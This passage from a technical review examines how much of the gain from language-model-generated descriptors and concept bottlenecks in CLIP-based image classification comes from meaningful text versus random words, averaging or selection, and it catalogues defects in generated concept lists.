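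These gains are hard to interpret because the selection used 20 labelled images per class for flowers, 29 for birds and 732 for ImageNet, and those images may account for part of the improvement. When Ma and colleagues selected from a pool that they label only "random", accuracy on flowers still rose to 66.12%, almost as high as with GPT-3's descriptors. The random pool gave no gain on satellite images (40.82%) and a gain of 1.6 points on textures, compared with 4.1 from GPT-3's pool. The words therefore seem to matter for satellite images and textures, while nearly all of the gain on flowers came from the labelled images.

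Differences in the number of descriptions also make the comparison harder. Esfandiarpoor and Bach's FuDD uses a language model to describe how pairs of easily confused classes differ. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it beat WaffleCLIP on all seven datasets, reaching 64.19% on ImageNet against 63.31%. But it used up to 1,842 descriptions per class against WaffleCLIP's 30, all containing the class name, so its advantage may come from the meaning of the descriptions, from averaging over more of them, or from both.

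### Descriptions tuned to the encoder

People who write descriptors guess which text will work well with CLIP. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, instead used the image-text model's similarity scores to train a language model, Mistral-7B, to write descriptions. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding each description for its average similarity to images of its class. A penalty kept the language model close to its original form so that its text would stay readable. They did this for seven image-text models, including CLIP, ALIGN and SigLIP, on six datasets of similar classes such as birds, flowers and cars. The tuned model answered 25 questions per class, and the answers served as prompts.

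The baseline was the average of the 80 hand-written templates, so averaging alone can't explain an improvement over it. The tuned descriptions outperformed this baseline in 33 of 42 combinations of model and dataset. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions for these 33 into those that give information about the class and those that don't, such as "Photo of {class} attracted my attention". Manual labels for 2,100 descriptions matched ChatGPT's 86.3% of the time.

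In ten of the 33 combinations, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative. For the other 23, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues classified the images with informative and uninformative descriptions separately. Informative descriptions beat the templates in 19 of these, but uninformative ones gave a considerable gain in 16. Uninformative text accounted for the improvement or contributed a lot to it in 26 of the 33 combinations.

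The share of the gain that came from information varied by dataset and model. For CLIP on flowers, accuracy was 63.31% with the templates, 72.19% with uninformative descriptions and 73.77% with informative ones, so most of the gain required no information about the flower. For CLIP on birds, uninformative descriptions lowered accuracy from 51.48% to 46.50%, and informative ones raised it to 52.88%. ALIGN gained most from information on aircraft, where accuracy was 12.42% with the templates, 14.79% with uninformative descriptions and 18.09% with informative ones. Many of the informative descriptions gave facts that a photograph doesn't show, such as where a bird lives.

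SigLIP's preferred descriptions often resembled website text. Adding "Click to enlarge." to a standard prompt raised its accuracy on dog breeds from 77.23% to 78.24%, while CLIP's fell slightly. This suggests that meaningless text may also help by making a prompt look more like the captions a model was trained on. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because SigLIP's training data is not public. Training shaped the tuned text to fit the images, so these results don't show that arbitrary strings would do as well.

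### Newer models and other measures

Averaging over prompts still helps newer encoders. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2, a 2025 model, on ImageNet. Accuracy was 83.38% with the bare class name, 84.53% with the best single template and 85.03% with the average of seven templates. Adding the bare name to the average raised accuracy to 85.09%. Assigning each image to the class of its single closest prompt, using the same eight texts per class, gave only 83.87%.

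Templates contain nothing specific to a class, and they lose accuracy when the maximum replaces the mean. GPT-3's descriptors behave like templates in this respect, but most of Ma and colleagues' selected descriptions do not.

Volkov and colleagues also found a template that worked surprisingly well. On polecats, "a origami {class name}" reached 84% and the next best template 52%, although ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" have the right label, so the template may have fitted the mislabelled images. The study did not test generated descriptors or random text, so it does not show whether SigLIP 2 uses descriptions better than CLIP does.

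Better language models may write more useful descriptions. According to *microCLIP* (2025), a method for adapting CLIP without labels, descriptions by GPT-4o gave higher average accuracy than those by GPT-3 and raised zero-shot accuracy on flowers by 3.12%. *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), where a classifier learns its classes in stages, replaced "A photo of a {class}" with descriptions by GPT-5.4. This improved performance on several of nine datasets, but overall performance was comparable to that of the original prompt.

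Roth and colleagues proposed WaffleCLIP as a sanity check for later methods. Some papers still use it as a baseline, including *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026), while others omit it. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) attributes its gains to choosing the most informative descriptions, but compares its zero-shot results only with plain CLIP and four other description methods, none of which uses random text. Its descriptions reached 89.47% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.32% for DCLIP and 88.80% for plain CLIP. Averaging could easily account for gaps this small.

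Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for a difference between random and generated text that accuracy doesn't measure. They removed the class names, pooled the remaining descriptors of all classes and scored every image against the pool, counting images with similar scores as neighbours. They then checked how many of an image's neighbours were also its neighbours in the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. On two bird datasets and CIFAR-100, generated descriptors matched DINOv2's neighbours much better than random text did, although classification accuracy was comparable.

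The result supports the view that generated descriptors carry visual information, but the pools of texts probably differed in size. WaffleCLIP uses the same strings for every class, so only a few distinct texts remain without the class names, while GPT-3's lists for hundreds of bird species leave many more. Scoring an image against more texts describes it in more detail, whatever the texts mean. Another reason for doubt is that real descriptors drawn at random and shared by all classes matched DINOv2 even less well than WaffleCLIP's random strings.

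## Why random concepts also work in trained bottlenecks (2023 to 2026)

Random words also do well in bottlenecks with a trained final layer, such as LaBo, because an image's CLIP scores for almost any few hundred texts contain most of the information in its embedding, and the final layer can learn to use it. Averaging over prompts can't explain this, because the concepts in these bottlenecks contain no class names.

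### Random words against GPT-3's concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, built the same kind of model as LaBo, using a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings. They then replaced GPT-3's concepts for the CUB birds with strings of one to five random English words. With 512 concepts, the random strings were as accurate as GPT-3's concepts. With 256, the random strings lost little accuracy, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply, while a well-chosen set of 64 GPT-3 concepts still reached 64% accuracy. They report that large concept lists performed like random words on all eight of their datasets.

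They also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings", such as "red wings". These phrases are more relevant to birds than random words are, but they were more accurate only when there were few concepts, and less accurate when there were many. With hundreds of concepts, variety evidently mattered more than relevance.

### How random scores give back the activation

A concept layer multiplies the backbone's activation by one row of numbers per concept. Suppose an activation has only two entries, (2, 1), and the three rows are random:

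| Name attached to the row | Random row | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a thick orange beak | (1, 2) | 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 |
| black wings | (−1, 1) | −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1 |
| a red crest | (3, 0) | 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6 |

The "red crest" score, 6, is three times the first entry of the activation, so that entry is 6 / 3 = 2. The "black wings" score, −1, is the second entry minus the first, so the second entry is −1 + 2 = 1. The three scores therefore determine the activation (2, 1) exactly.

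The final layer can do this in one step. Suppose the original classifier computes the score for "cardinal" as the first entry plus three times the second, which is 5, and the score for "blue jay" as twice the first entry, which is 4. The final layer gets the same results from the concept scores:

cardinal = 3 × "black wings" + 4/3 × "a red crest" = −3 + 8 = 5

blue jay = 2/3 × "a red crest" = 4

These formulas match the original classifier on every image. For this image, the explanation would be that "a red crest" added 8 to the cardinal's score and "black wings" subtracted 3. That sounds sensible even though the rows are random and any name could go with any row.

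Two of the three concepts would have been enough to recover the activation, because it has two entries. A model with only "a thick orange beak" couldn't distinguish the activations (2, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 2), which all score 4 on that concept. In general, exact recovery takes as many concepts as the activation has entries, provided no concept's row is a weighted sum of the others. Random rows almost certainly meet this condition.

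Yan and colleagues conjecture that random words work because their CLIP embeddings are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Recovery doesn't require right angles, as the three rows above show, but angles do matter in practice. Suppose the rows for "red wings" and "yellow wings" are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The activation (2, 1) then scores 2 and 2.1, and recovering its second entry means multiplying the difference of 0.1 by 10. The final layer therefore needs large weights of opposite sign, which a sparsity penalty discourages and a short training run may never reach. This probably explains why the "wings" phrases did worse than random words in large numbers.

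Many published bottlenecks have more concepts than their backbone has activations. LaBo uses 10,000 concepts for the CUB bird dataset, and the LF-CBM for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts on a backbone with 2,048 activations. With a dense final layer, either could nearly match the accuracy of a linear classifier on the backbone's activations, whatever its concepts were called. This helps explain why LaBo did equally well with concepts from GPT-3, WordNet and Wikipedia.

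### How many random concepts are enough

Random words lost little accuracy on the bird dataset even with half as many concepts as CLIP's embedding has dimensions, so exact recovery of the embedding can't be the whole explanation. Several arguments, based on different assumptions, show how fewer concepts can be enough.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that the expected error of a random concept layer approaches zero as the number of concepts approaches the width of the activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite this result for the case where the activations have no special structure. A geometric argument leads to the same limit. An ordinary linear classifier has one vector per class, and the final layer can reproduce only the part of that vector that lies in the span of the concept vectors. If K concept vectors point in uniformly random directions in d dimensions, that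 part has on average K/d of the vector's squared length. With 512 dimensions, 480 concepts miss about 6% of the squared length on average and 256 concepts miss half, so this argument alone doesn't explain why 256 random words did so well.

By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, projecting a finite set of points, here the activations of a set of images, onto enough random directions nearly preserves all the distances between them, with high probability. The number of directions needed depends on the number of points and the acceptable distortion, but not on the dimension of the original activations. The projection also approximately preserves dot products, so projecting a class vector onto the same directions gives final-layer weights that roughly reproduce the original class scores.

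The guarantee from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is loose. To keep changes in squared distances between n points within a fraction ε, a standard version requires at least 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3) directions. For 50,000 images and ε = 0.5, that is about 520, more than the 512 entries of the CLIP embedding. The lemma is more useful for much wider activations, and it doesn't explain good results with a few dozen random words.

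Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore add an assumption about the activations. According to the manifold hypothesis, the activations that real images produce lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, m, than the space around it. A version of the lemma for such surfaces gives the required number of random directions as

K = O(m × log(d V R / (τ ε)) × log(1/p) / ε²)

Here d is the width of the activation, ε the allowed distortion and p the probability of failure. V is the volume of the surface, R describes how regularly one can cover it with points, and 1/τ bounds how sharply it curves. K grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. The result holds for every activation on the surface, including those of images not yet collected.

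Schmalwasser and colleagues infer high accuracy from preserved distances by assuming that the classifier after the bottleneck, for example a small neural network, is flexible enough to undo the projection. The usual final layer, however, is linear. They also note that the manifold hypothesis has empirical support but may fail in some settings.

Their second argument constructs the classifier explicitly, under three assumptions. The activations lie exactly on a flat m-dimensional subspace, the original classifier is linear up to its softmax, and the concept layer consists of at least m rows drawn from a normal distribution, possibly followed by a reversible function such as tanh. An activation a can then be written as Uz, where U is a fixed matrix that describes the subspace and z is a list of m numbers. If P is the matrix of random rows, the concept scores are PUz after undoing any such function.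 The matrix PU has m independent columns with probability 1, so one can solve for z, rebuild a and apply the original classifier.

In the example with two entries, suppose every activation has the form z × (2, 1). The single row (1, 2) then gives the score 4z, and dividing by 4 gives z. One random concept is now enough because the activations (4, 0) and (0, 2), which give the same score as (2, 1), no longer occur.

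This recovery is exact for every image, while the result of Srivastava and colleagues holds on average. It requires the strong assumption that activations lie in a flat subspace, and real activations are at best close to one. A linear final layer also can't undo a tanh, but this hardly matters for PCBMs and LF-CBMs, whose concept layers don't use one. A sparsity penalty is a bigger obstacle because the construction may need every concept score for every class.

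All these arguments are about evenly spread random directions, but random words aren't evenly spread, because CLIP places most texts in one region of its embedding space. The theory makes the result of Yan and colleagues plausible but doesn't predict the number of words at which accuracy falls.

### Random directions in real networks

Midavaine, Go and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues and found that a PCBM with random concept vectors can still be highly accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues built on that set-up. They drew each concept vector from a normal distribution, scaled it to length 1 and froze it, then trained only the sparse linear final layer. They used CLIP's ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 for the CUB birds and a small network for Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes.

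On all four datasets, the accuracy of random bottlenecks climbed towards that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of random vectors grew. PCBMs, LF-CBMs and VLG-CBMs (which get their concept labels from an object detector) did only marginally better than random bottlenecks of the same size. Their concepts came from several sources, including Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3.5.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's activations from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as the number of vectors grew. This fits the recovery explanation but doesn't prove that the final layer classifies by rebuilding activations. The final layer had a sparsity penalty throughout, so a penalty of that strength does not prevent random concepts from working.

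If a bottleneck with meaningful concepts and one with random vectors of the same size are about equally accurate, we can't tell them apart by accuracy. Comparisons between methods have the same problem, because a new method that gains a point of accuracy over LF-CBM may have better concepts, or it may only preserve more of the activation.

A particular model's concepts may still be meaningful, even though random concepts also work. A concept layer that detected 500 properties perfectly would probably also preserve most of the activation's information and reach about the same accuracy. Telling meaningful concepts from meaningless ones requires checking the concept scores themselves, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did on the synthetic shapes, where the true concepts are known (a later section covers the results).

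The experiments also compare models of equal size. Clearly beating 30 random concepts is a meaningful but limited test of a 30-concept bottleneck, because its concepts might separate the classes for reasons unrelated to their names.

### Short lists chosen with class labels

If accuracy is a weak test of long lists, one response is to use short ones, where random words fail. Yan and colleagues developed a method that finds a fixed number K of concepts for a dataset. It first learns K vectors in CLIP's embedding space that separate the classes well, without regard to language. A penalty keeps these vectors near the region where the embeddings of GPT-3's concepts lie. The method then replaces each vector with the closest unused concept and trains a new linear layer to predict the classes from the CLIP scores for the K chosen concepts.

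On the CUB birds the search did far better than simpler ways of choosing, as these accuracies in percent show:

| How the concepts were chosen | 8 concepts | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 31.67 | 48.55 | 60.27 |
| At random from GPT-3's list | 7.02 | 25.98 | 40.58 |
| One from each cluster of similar concepts | 16.83 | 21.02 | 32.76 |
| CUB's own attributes, scored by CLIP | 12.64 | 26.41 | 28.69 |

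In the same comparison, LaBo reached 62.61% with 400 concepts, and the 32 well-chosen concepts came within three points of that. The search mattered much less on CIFAR-100, where 32 chosen concepts reached 66.30% and 32 random ones from the list reached 64.34%.

Without the penalty, accuracy with 32 concepts on the bird dataset fell to 55.88%, presumably because the learned vectors were further from any real phrase and more was lost in replacing them with phrases.

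A list of 32 concepts is short enough for a person to read, and a random list of that length would do much worse. But as when images are used to select descriptors, the search can pick a phrase that doesn't fit what its score measures. When Yan and colleagues let the search choose from concepts that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes, it reached 60.41% on the birds, slightly more than with concepts written for birds. This may be because ImageNet contains many birds. A stricter control would run the same search over a large pool of random words.

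In the same experiments, a linear classifier trained on CUB's 312 human-labelled attributes reached 47.38% accuracy. CLIP's scores for the same attributes reached 52.60%, and 312 of GPT-3's concepts reached 65.17%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the human labels are noisier than CLIP's similarities. The labels are noisy, but CLIP's scores also have an advantage that doesn't depend on describing the bird correctly. Each score is a graded number computed from the whole embedding, so 312 of them can preserve much of CLIP's information about the species.

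### Trees of small bottlenecks

Another response is to keep many concepts but use only a few of them for each decision. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) arrange the classes in a tree by averaging the CLIP image embeddings of each class and repeatedly merging the closest groups, so cats join dogs before they join trucks. Each branching point has its own concepts and a small linear layer with a softmax, which gives a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor for that class. If a photograph goes to "animal" with probability 0.98, from there to "domesticated" with 0.95 and from there to "cat" with 0.90, the product for "cat" is about 0.84.

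The tree separates concepts that a flat bottleneck mixes. For one photograph of a cat, the flat model's most active concepts included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which are in the tree's vehicle branch.

Wang and Paschke argue that a flat bottleneck needs on the order of d random concepts to keep the classes separable, where d is the width of the embedding. A tree with m branching points needs on the order of m × d, because each branching point needs its own set. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with random phrases of one to five dictionary words, a CLIP model with 512-entry embeddings and a tree with four branching points. A linear probe on the embeddings reached about 94.6%. Accuracies are in percent, averaged over three runs:

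| Random phrases in total | Flat bottleneck | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.46 | 30.11 |
| 16 | 72.02 | 41.90 |
| 32 | 84.01 | 60.76 |
| 64 | 89.78 | 75.95 |
| 128 | 91.26 | 86.30 |
| 256 | 92.25 | 88.94 |
| 512 | 92.63 | 90.39 |

The flat model needed only 64 meaningless phrases, an eighth of the embedding's width, to reach almost 90%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which CLIP separates easily, so the d phrases in the argument are enough, but far fewer will do. The same is true of the tree.

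The tree did resist random phrases, mainly because it limited how many each branching point could use. When each branching point got as many phrases as the whole flat model, the tree and the flat model were about equally accurate, for example 88.94% against 89.68% with 64 phrases. With 60 phrases in total, accuracy fell from 88.41% with one branching point to 71.86% with four and 54.05% with nine. A sparsity penalty on the flat model had a similar effect, so the resistance comes from limiting the number of concepts per decision. Other researchers set such a limit directly with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts that count towards each class. However, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) find in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that class information can still leak in if the concept labels depend on the class.

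Wang and Paschke then compared random phrases with concepts from LaBo's lists, using equal numbers of concepts and no sparsity penalty:

| Dataset (concepts) | Linear probe | Flat, random | Flat, LaBo | Tree, random | Tree, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (60) | 94.59 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 76.46 | 91.59 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 77.53 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 62.00 | 72.29 |
| Human actions (202) | 95.00 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 72.76 | 84.60 |
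| CUB birds (400) | 71.68 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 47.08 | 65.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet (400) | 75.25 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 64.89 | 70.79 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 73.03 | 72.82 | 72.86 | 69.61 | 72.88 |

On ImageNet, a flat bottleneck of 1,000 random phrases scored within 0.21 points of the linear probe and 0.04 points of LaBo, so the choice of phrases made no measurable difference at that size.

The birds are the exception, with a gap of 13 points between LaBo's concepts and random phrases. This seems to conflict with the results of Yan and colleagues, who used the same CLIP model and found little loss with 256 random strings. Differences in training may explain the conflict. Yan and colleagues trained the final layer for up to 5,000 passes over the data, while Wang and Paschke stopped after at most 200 and set aside a fifth of an already small training set. Random text embeddings lie close together, so the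 final layer may need long training to find the large opposing weights that separate them. If so, a random-concept control with too little training will make real concepts look better than they are.

Even so, the random phrases gave higher accuracy on the bird images than the classifier Yan and colleagues trained on human labels. The training set-ups differed, but human labels evidently don't guarantee higher accuracy than random phrases scored by CLIP.

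For the size of the gap, Wang and Paschke propose a measure called semantic improvement over random concepts (SIR):

SIR = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts

On CIFAR-10, SIR was 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo. The two had almost the same accuracy with real concepts, so nearly all of the difference comes from the tree's lower accuracy with random ones. This is the intended effect, but the comparison favours the real concepts because a selection step used class labels to pick the tree's most useful ones from a larger pool.

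A separate test isolated the selection step. On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 76.46% with random phrases, 81.25% with concepts drawn at random from LaBo's lists, and 92.26% with selected concepts, so most of the gain came from selection by class labels. On human actions, the corresponding figures were 72.76%, 81.79% and 85.44%, so most of the gain came from the words in LaBo's lists.

A tree that does poorly with random phrases can still use wrong concepts to reach a correct prediction. The model correctly classified a photograph of a belted kingfisher with "orange streaks" among its active concepts, though the bird had none. It also recognised a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, with a path probability of 98.8%, but relied on "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool", which Wang and Paschke suspect came from the word "clean" in the class name.

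## Defects in generated concept lists (2023 to 2026)

A language model writes a concept list from class names alone, so errors enter a bottleneck before CLIP scores any images. Some concepts cannot be seen in a photograph. Others contradict or repeat each other, restate the class, describe a different meaning of its name, never occur in the images, or fit too many classes. Most of these defects hardly change accuracy, so they are easy to miss.

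### What goes wrong in the lists

The most obvious defect is that some concepts are not visual. Roth and colleagues found "sour and spicy smell" in a food list, and De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among concepts for skin lesions. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, mention the taste of food and the behaviour of birds. CLIP probably scores a sour smell higher for dishes whose captions mention sourness, so the concept can help the classifier while misrepresenting the evidence.

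Contradictory concepts for one class, such as "steamed" and "fried", can each be true of some photographs, but DCLIP averages their scores, which can lower the score of the correct class. Suppose a photograph of steamed dumplings scores 0.28 for "steamed" and 0.22 for "fried". The dumpling class then averages 0.25 and scores lower than a class whose only descriptor is "steamed", which gets 0.28. A trained final layer is less affected because it can give both concepts larger weights.

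When a class name has several meanings, the language model may describe the wrong one. GPT-3 listed "webbed feet" as a feature of the dish Peking duck and gave the A300 airliner the features of a camera. In a food dataset, "webbed feet" slightly lowers the dish's score in every comparison. If the dataset also contained live ducks, it would raise the dish's score on their photographs. Swapping whole lists between classes is the extreme case of this error, and it lowered DCLIP's accuracy.

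Concepts that restate the class name raise accuracy, because CLIP recognises class names well. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model without any of their filters, and its three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car". With the filters on, the largest weights were on four wheels and a steering wheel. The unfiltered model is close to zero-shot classification, and its explanation is circular because the concepts only repeat the class.

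Those three phrases also repeat one another. The same list included another pair of near-duplicates, "4 wheels" and "four wheels". The final layer can split its weight between near-duplicates, which makes each look less important than the property they describe. Duplicates also make corrections harder, because a person who sets "four wheels" to zero leaves "4 wheels" unchanged.

Some concepts are visual but never appear in the dataset. De Santis and colleagues found "medical report" in a list for skin-lesion photographs, and the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model gave "a bed" a small positive weight for "automobile". A concept neuron trained on images without beds can't learn to detect them, so it learns whatever makes some of those images score higher than others for "a bed".

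The last defect is that some concepts are too broad to separate similar classes. Sammani and Deligiannis point out that "can be hung from a tree", which a language model wrote for a swing, also fits monkeys. Roth and colleagues suspect a similar fault in GPT-3's descriptors for related car models. Oikarinen and colleagues identify gaps in the concept list as a distinct source of error in their ImageNet model. The model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider, and they note that the patterns separating two snake species are hard to put into words. Only this defect directly limits accuracy, since no final layer can separate classes with the same concept scores. However, graded scores may leak enough other information to separate the classes.

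### What automatic filters catch

LF-CBM's five filters target several of these defects, and Oikarinen and colleagues measured what each one does by switching it off. Accuracies are in percent:

| Filter switched off | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.26 | 142 | 71.89 | 4,380 |
| Length | 86.55 | 146 | 71.88 | 5,347 |
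| Similarity to class names | 86.74 | 148 | 71.93 | 4,671 |
| Similarity to other concepts | 86.42 | 151 | 70.90 | 6,515 |
| CLIP score on the images | 86.41 | 147 | 71.92 | 4,478 |
| Neuron's agreement with CLIP | 86.33 | 147 | 71.88 | 4,462 |
| All five | 86.56 | 177 | – | 9,087 |

Removing the filters barely changes accuracy. The one visible drop, on ImageNet without the near-duplicate filter, probably occurs because the optimiser could not make the final layer as sparse with so many concepts. The researchers ran out of memory when they tried to train on all 9,087 concepts. They had not expected the filters to raise accuracy, since the filters are meant to make the model readable and reduce the compute needed for training. But the table also means that accuracy cannot be used to detect repeated concepts, such as "a car" appearing three times in a list.

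The filters removed 4,707 concepts on ImageNet. Turning off only the CLIP-score filter would have kept 98 of these, and turning off only the last filter would have kept 82. The two filters that use images therefore added little to the three that use only text, although some concepts may have failed both image filters and so appear in neither count.

The published explanations include some defective concepts that passed the filters. The Places365 model has weights on "good acoustics", which an image cannot show, alongside sensible concepts such as "a stage at one end". It also has both "seats for legislators" and "rows of seats for legislators", whose similarity must have been below the cutoff for duplicates. The ImageNet list contains "a poodle", although three ImageNet classes are kinds of poodle.

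"Good acoustics" probably passed because CLIP gives photographs of concert halls high scores for the phrase. Both image filters rely on CLIP, so they miss any error that CLIP makes consistently. They can also delete good concepts, as they did with "legs" on CIFAR-10.

The text filters compare phrases with class names and with each other, so they can catch concepts that restate a class name or repeat another concept, but none checks whether a concept is true of the class that prompted it. They can keep "webbed feet" for the dish "Peking duck" because the two phrases are not close in meaning, and they can keep both "steamed" and "fried" because the two words are not similar enough for one to be deleted. LF-CBM is less exposed to such errors than DCLIP because it pools the concepts of all classes and learns which to use during training. A wrong-sense concept then does harm only if the final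 layer gives it weight.

A score cutoff tuned for one version of CLIP also has to be retuned for other image-text models. Tapli (2026) scored images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet against a relevant and an irrelevant concept list, using CLIP, SigLIP, SAIL and FLAIR. The distributions of the 100 highest scores per image differed substantially between the models in scale and spread.

### Other sources, prompts and wordings

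A better source of concepts might avoid these defects. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet, the database that PCBMs use, and kept the same filters. ConceptNet works best with common single words, so they split longer class names and looked up each part. "Great white shark" became "great", "white" and "shark", which can easily bring in concepts for the wrong sense of a word.

| Source of the list | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
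|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| ConceptNet | 86.30 | 63.62 | 2.19 | 42.49 | 71.52 |

GPT-3's advantage over ConceptNet is 1.5 points or less except on the birds, where ConceptNet has almost nothing for names like "Groove billed Ani". ConceptNet's score of 2.19% there probably reflects a nearly empty list more than a bad one, since a few hundred random words did well on the same birds. The comparison shows that GPT-3 can write something for any class, but it is weak evidence that its concepts are accurate.

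Newer language models and more careful prompts also make little difference to accuracy. Sammani and Deligiannis generated descriptors for ImageNet with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, using four prompts in all. They measured accuracy and the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of descriptors for the same class, where lower similarity means more varied descriptors. Menon and Vondrick's prompt with GPT-3.5 gave 67.93% accuracy and a similarity of 0.206. The best combination, GPT-4o-mini with a prompt asking which physical features make a class "different from others of the same type", gave 68.56% and 0.151.

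The lists became less repetitive, and accuracy rose by 0.63 points. Sammani and Deligiannis treat accuracy as a measure of how relevant the descriptors are to a class. This is hard to accept after WaffleCLIP, because random strings also raise accuracy when the class name is in the prompt, as it almost certainly was here. Greater variety doesn't show that the descriptors are true either.

Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, raise a different objection to GPT-3's lists, that small changes in them can change the explanation. They tested an LF-CBM on a photograph of an operating room, then slightly altered the concept words and the input. Before the change, the concepts with the largest weights included "surgery" and "anesthesia". Afterwards they included "a semiconductor plant" and "a showerhead", and the prediction changed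 to "clean room".

They measure such changes with the top-k overlap, the share of the k strongest concepts that two explanations have in common:

V_k(x, x′) = |T_k(x) ∩ T_k(x′)| / k

T_k(x) is the set of the k largest entries in the list of concept scores x. In the operating-room example, the two explanations each show seven concepts and share only "a surgical table" and "a large, sterile space", so the overlap is 2/7, or about 0.29.

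Lai and colleagues' repair retrains the concept layer on a frozen backbone with four goals. The strongest concepts should overlap with those of the original LF-CBM, the predictions should stay close to the original ones, and both should change little under the worst small disturbance of the concept scores. On four datasets, they report more stable explanations than the baselines and a minimal loss of accuracy.

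Oikarinen and colleagues similarly found that a regenerated list gave the same accuracy but often different explanations. Lai and colleagues call a concept faithful if it is stable in this sense, which is a weaker requirement than tracking the named property. A neuron called "webbed feet" that responds steadily to roast duck would meet all four goals. Because two of the goals tie the new model to the old one, the repair also tends to preserve flaws in the original concepts.

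### Lists that start from the images

The more direct fix is to show a model the data before it names any concepts. De Santis et al. and Gong et al. both do this, first using a sparse autoencoder (covered in a later section) to extract recurring directions from the backbone's activations. The concept list then depends on how these directions are named.

De Santis and colleagues have GPT-4.1 name each direction by showing it ten photographs that activate the direction strongly and ten that don't. Half of the second group closely resemble the first, so that the name has to capture a fine difference. They forbid class names and repeat the request if GPT-4.1 uses one. They then merge names with nearly identical text embeddings. Naming costs about two US cents per concept.

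A concept list generated from images is unlikely to include "medical report", but it can contain other errors. To show GPT-4.1 where a direction responds, the researchers highlight that region of each photograph. For moles, some of the resulting concepts described skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 gave too much weight to the highlighted skin around the mole.

De Santis and colleagues also tested how well a concept layer can learn each kind of list. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it, so 50% is guessing. The comparison model is a version of VLG-CBM, with concepts from a language model and labels from an object detector:

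| Dataset | Language-model list, average | Worst tenth of concepts | Image-based list, average | Worst tenth of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 62.03 | 45.60 | 90.04 | 79.05 |
| Skin lesions | 73.37 | 52.92 | 80.57 | 66.98 |

On the bird photographs, the worst tenth of the language model's concepts did worse than guessing, as one would expect of phrases that match nothing consistent in the images. But the better list explains only part of the gap. GPT-4.1 labelled the concepts of the image-based list, and it may label better than the detector. It also labelled only images that activated a direction strongly or not at all. These are easier to separate than a full test set, although half of the inactive images were chosen because they resembled the active ones. De Santis and colleagues stress that the labels are not ground truth, so a high score shows that a concept is learnable,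 not that its name is right.

Gong and colleagues add a check on the text. A multimodal version of Llama 3.2 describes the photographs that activate a direction most, and DeepSeek-V3, a language model, condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. It then scores each candidate, giving high scores only to concepts that are visible, help tell classes apart and don't describe the background. This filter doesn't use CLIP, so it can reject "good acoustics" based on the meaning of the words.

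At each step, a greedy search adds the remaining candidate that most improves the reconstruction of CLIP's image embeddings from the concepts' text embeddings. It skips any concept whose embedding is a weighted sum of those already chosen. This removes exact redundancy, but "four wheels" and "4 wheels" could both pass because their embeddings differ slightly.

Average accuracy over the 11 datasets LaBo used was 86.97%, between LaBo's and the linear probe's. With the same selection method, lists from a language model or from WordNet gave lower accuracy. These gains are weak evidence about the names, because the search is designed to preserve CLIP's embedding.

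The human ratings are better evidence. Gong and colleagues showed 39 volunteers images from five datasets, each with the model's prediction and top concepts. The volunteers rated the concepts from 1 to 5 on how visually identifiable they were, how faithfully they described the image and how clear their causal link to the class was. The full method scored higher than concepts that a language model had written from class names, and higher than the same method without DeepSeek-V3's scoring. The second result suggests that a text-only check of meaning is worth adding to any generated list.

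Even so, some of the published concepts are poor. One of the top three concepts for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, a long-haired dog, is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". For skin lesions, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" is the first concept for both a basal cell carcinoma, a cancer, and a harmless mole. Gong and colleagues say that general-purpose models may be poor at describing skin tumours in specialist terms.

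### Choosing a set in theory

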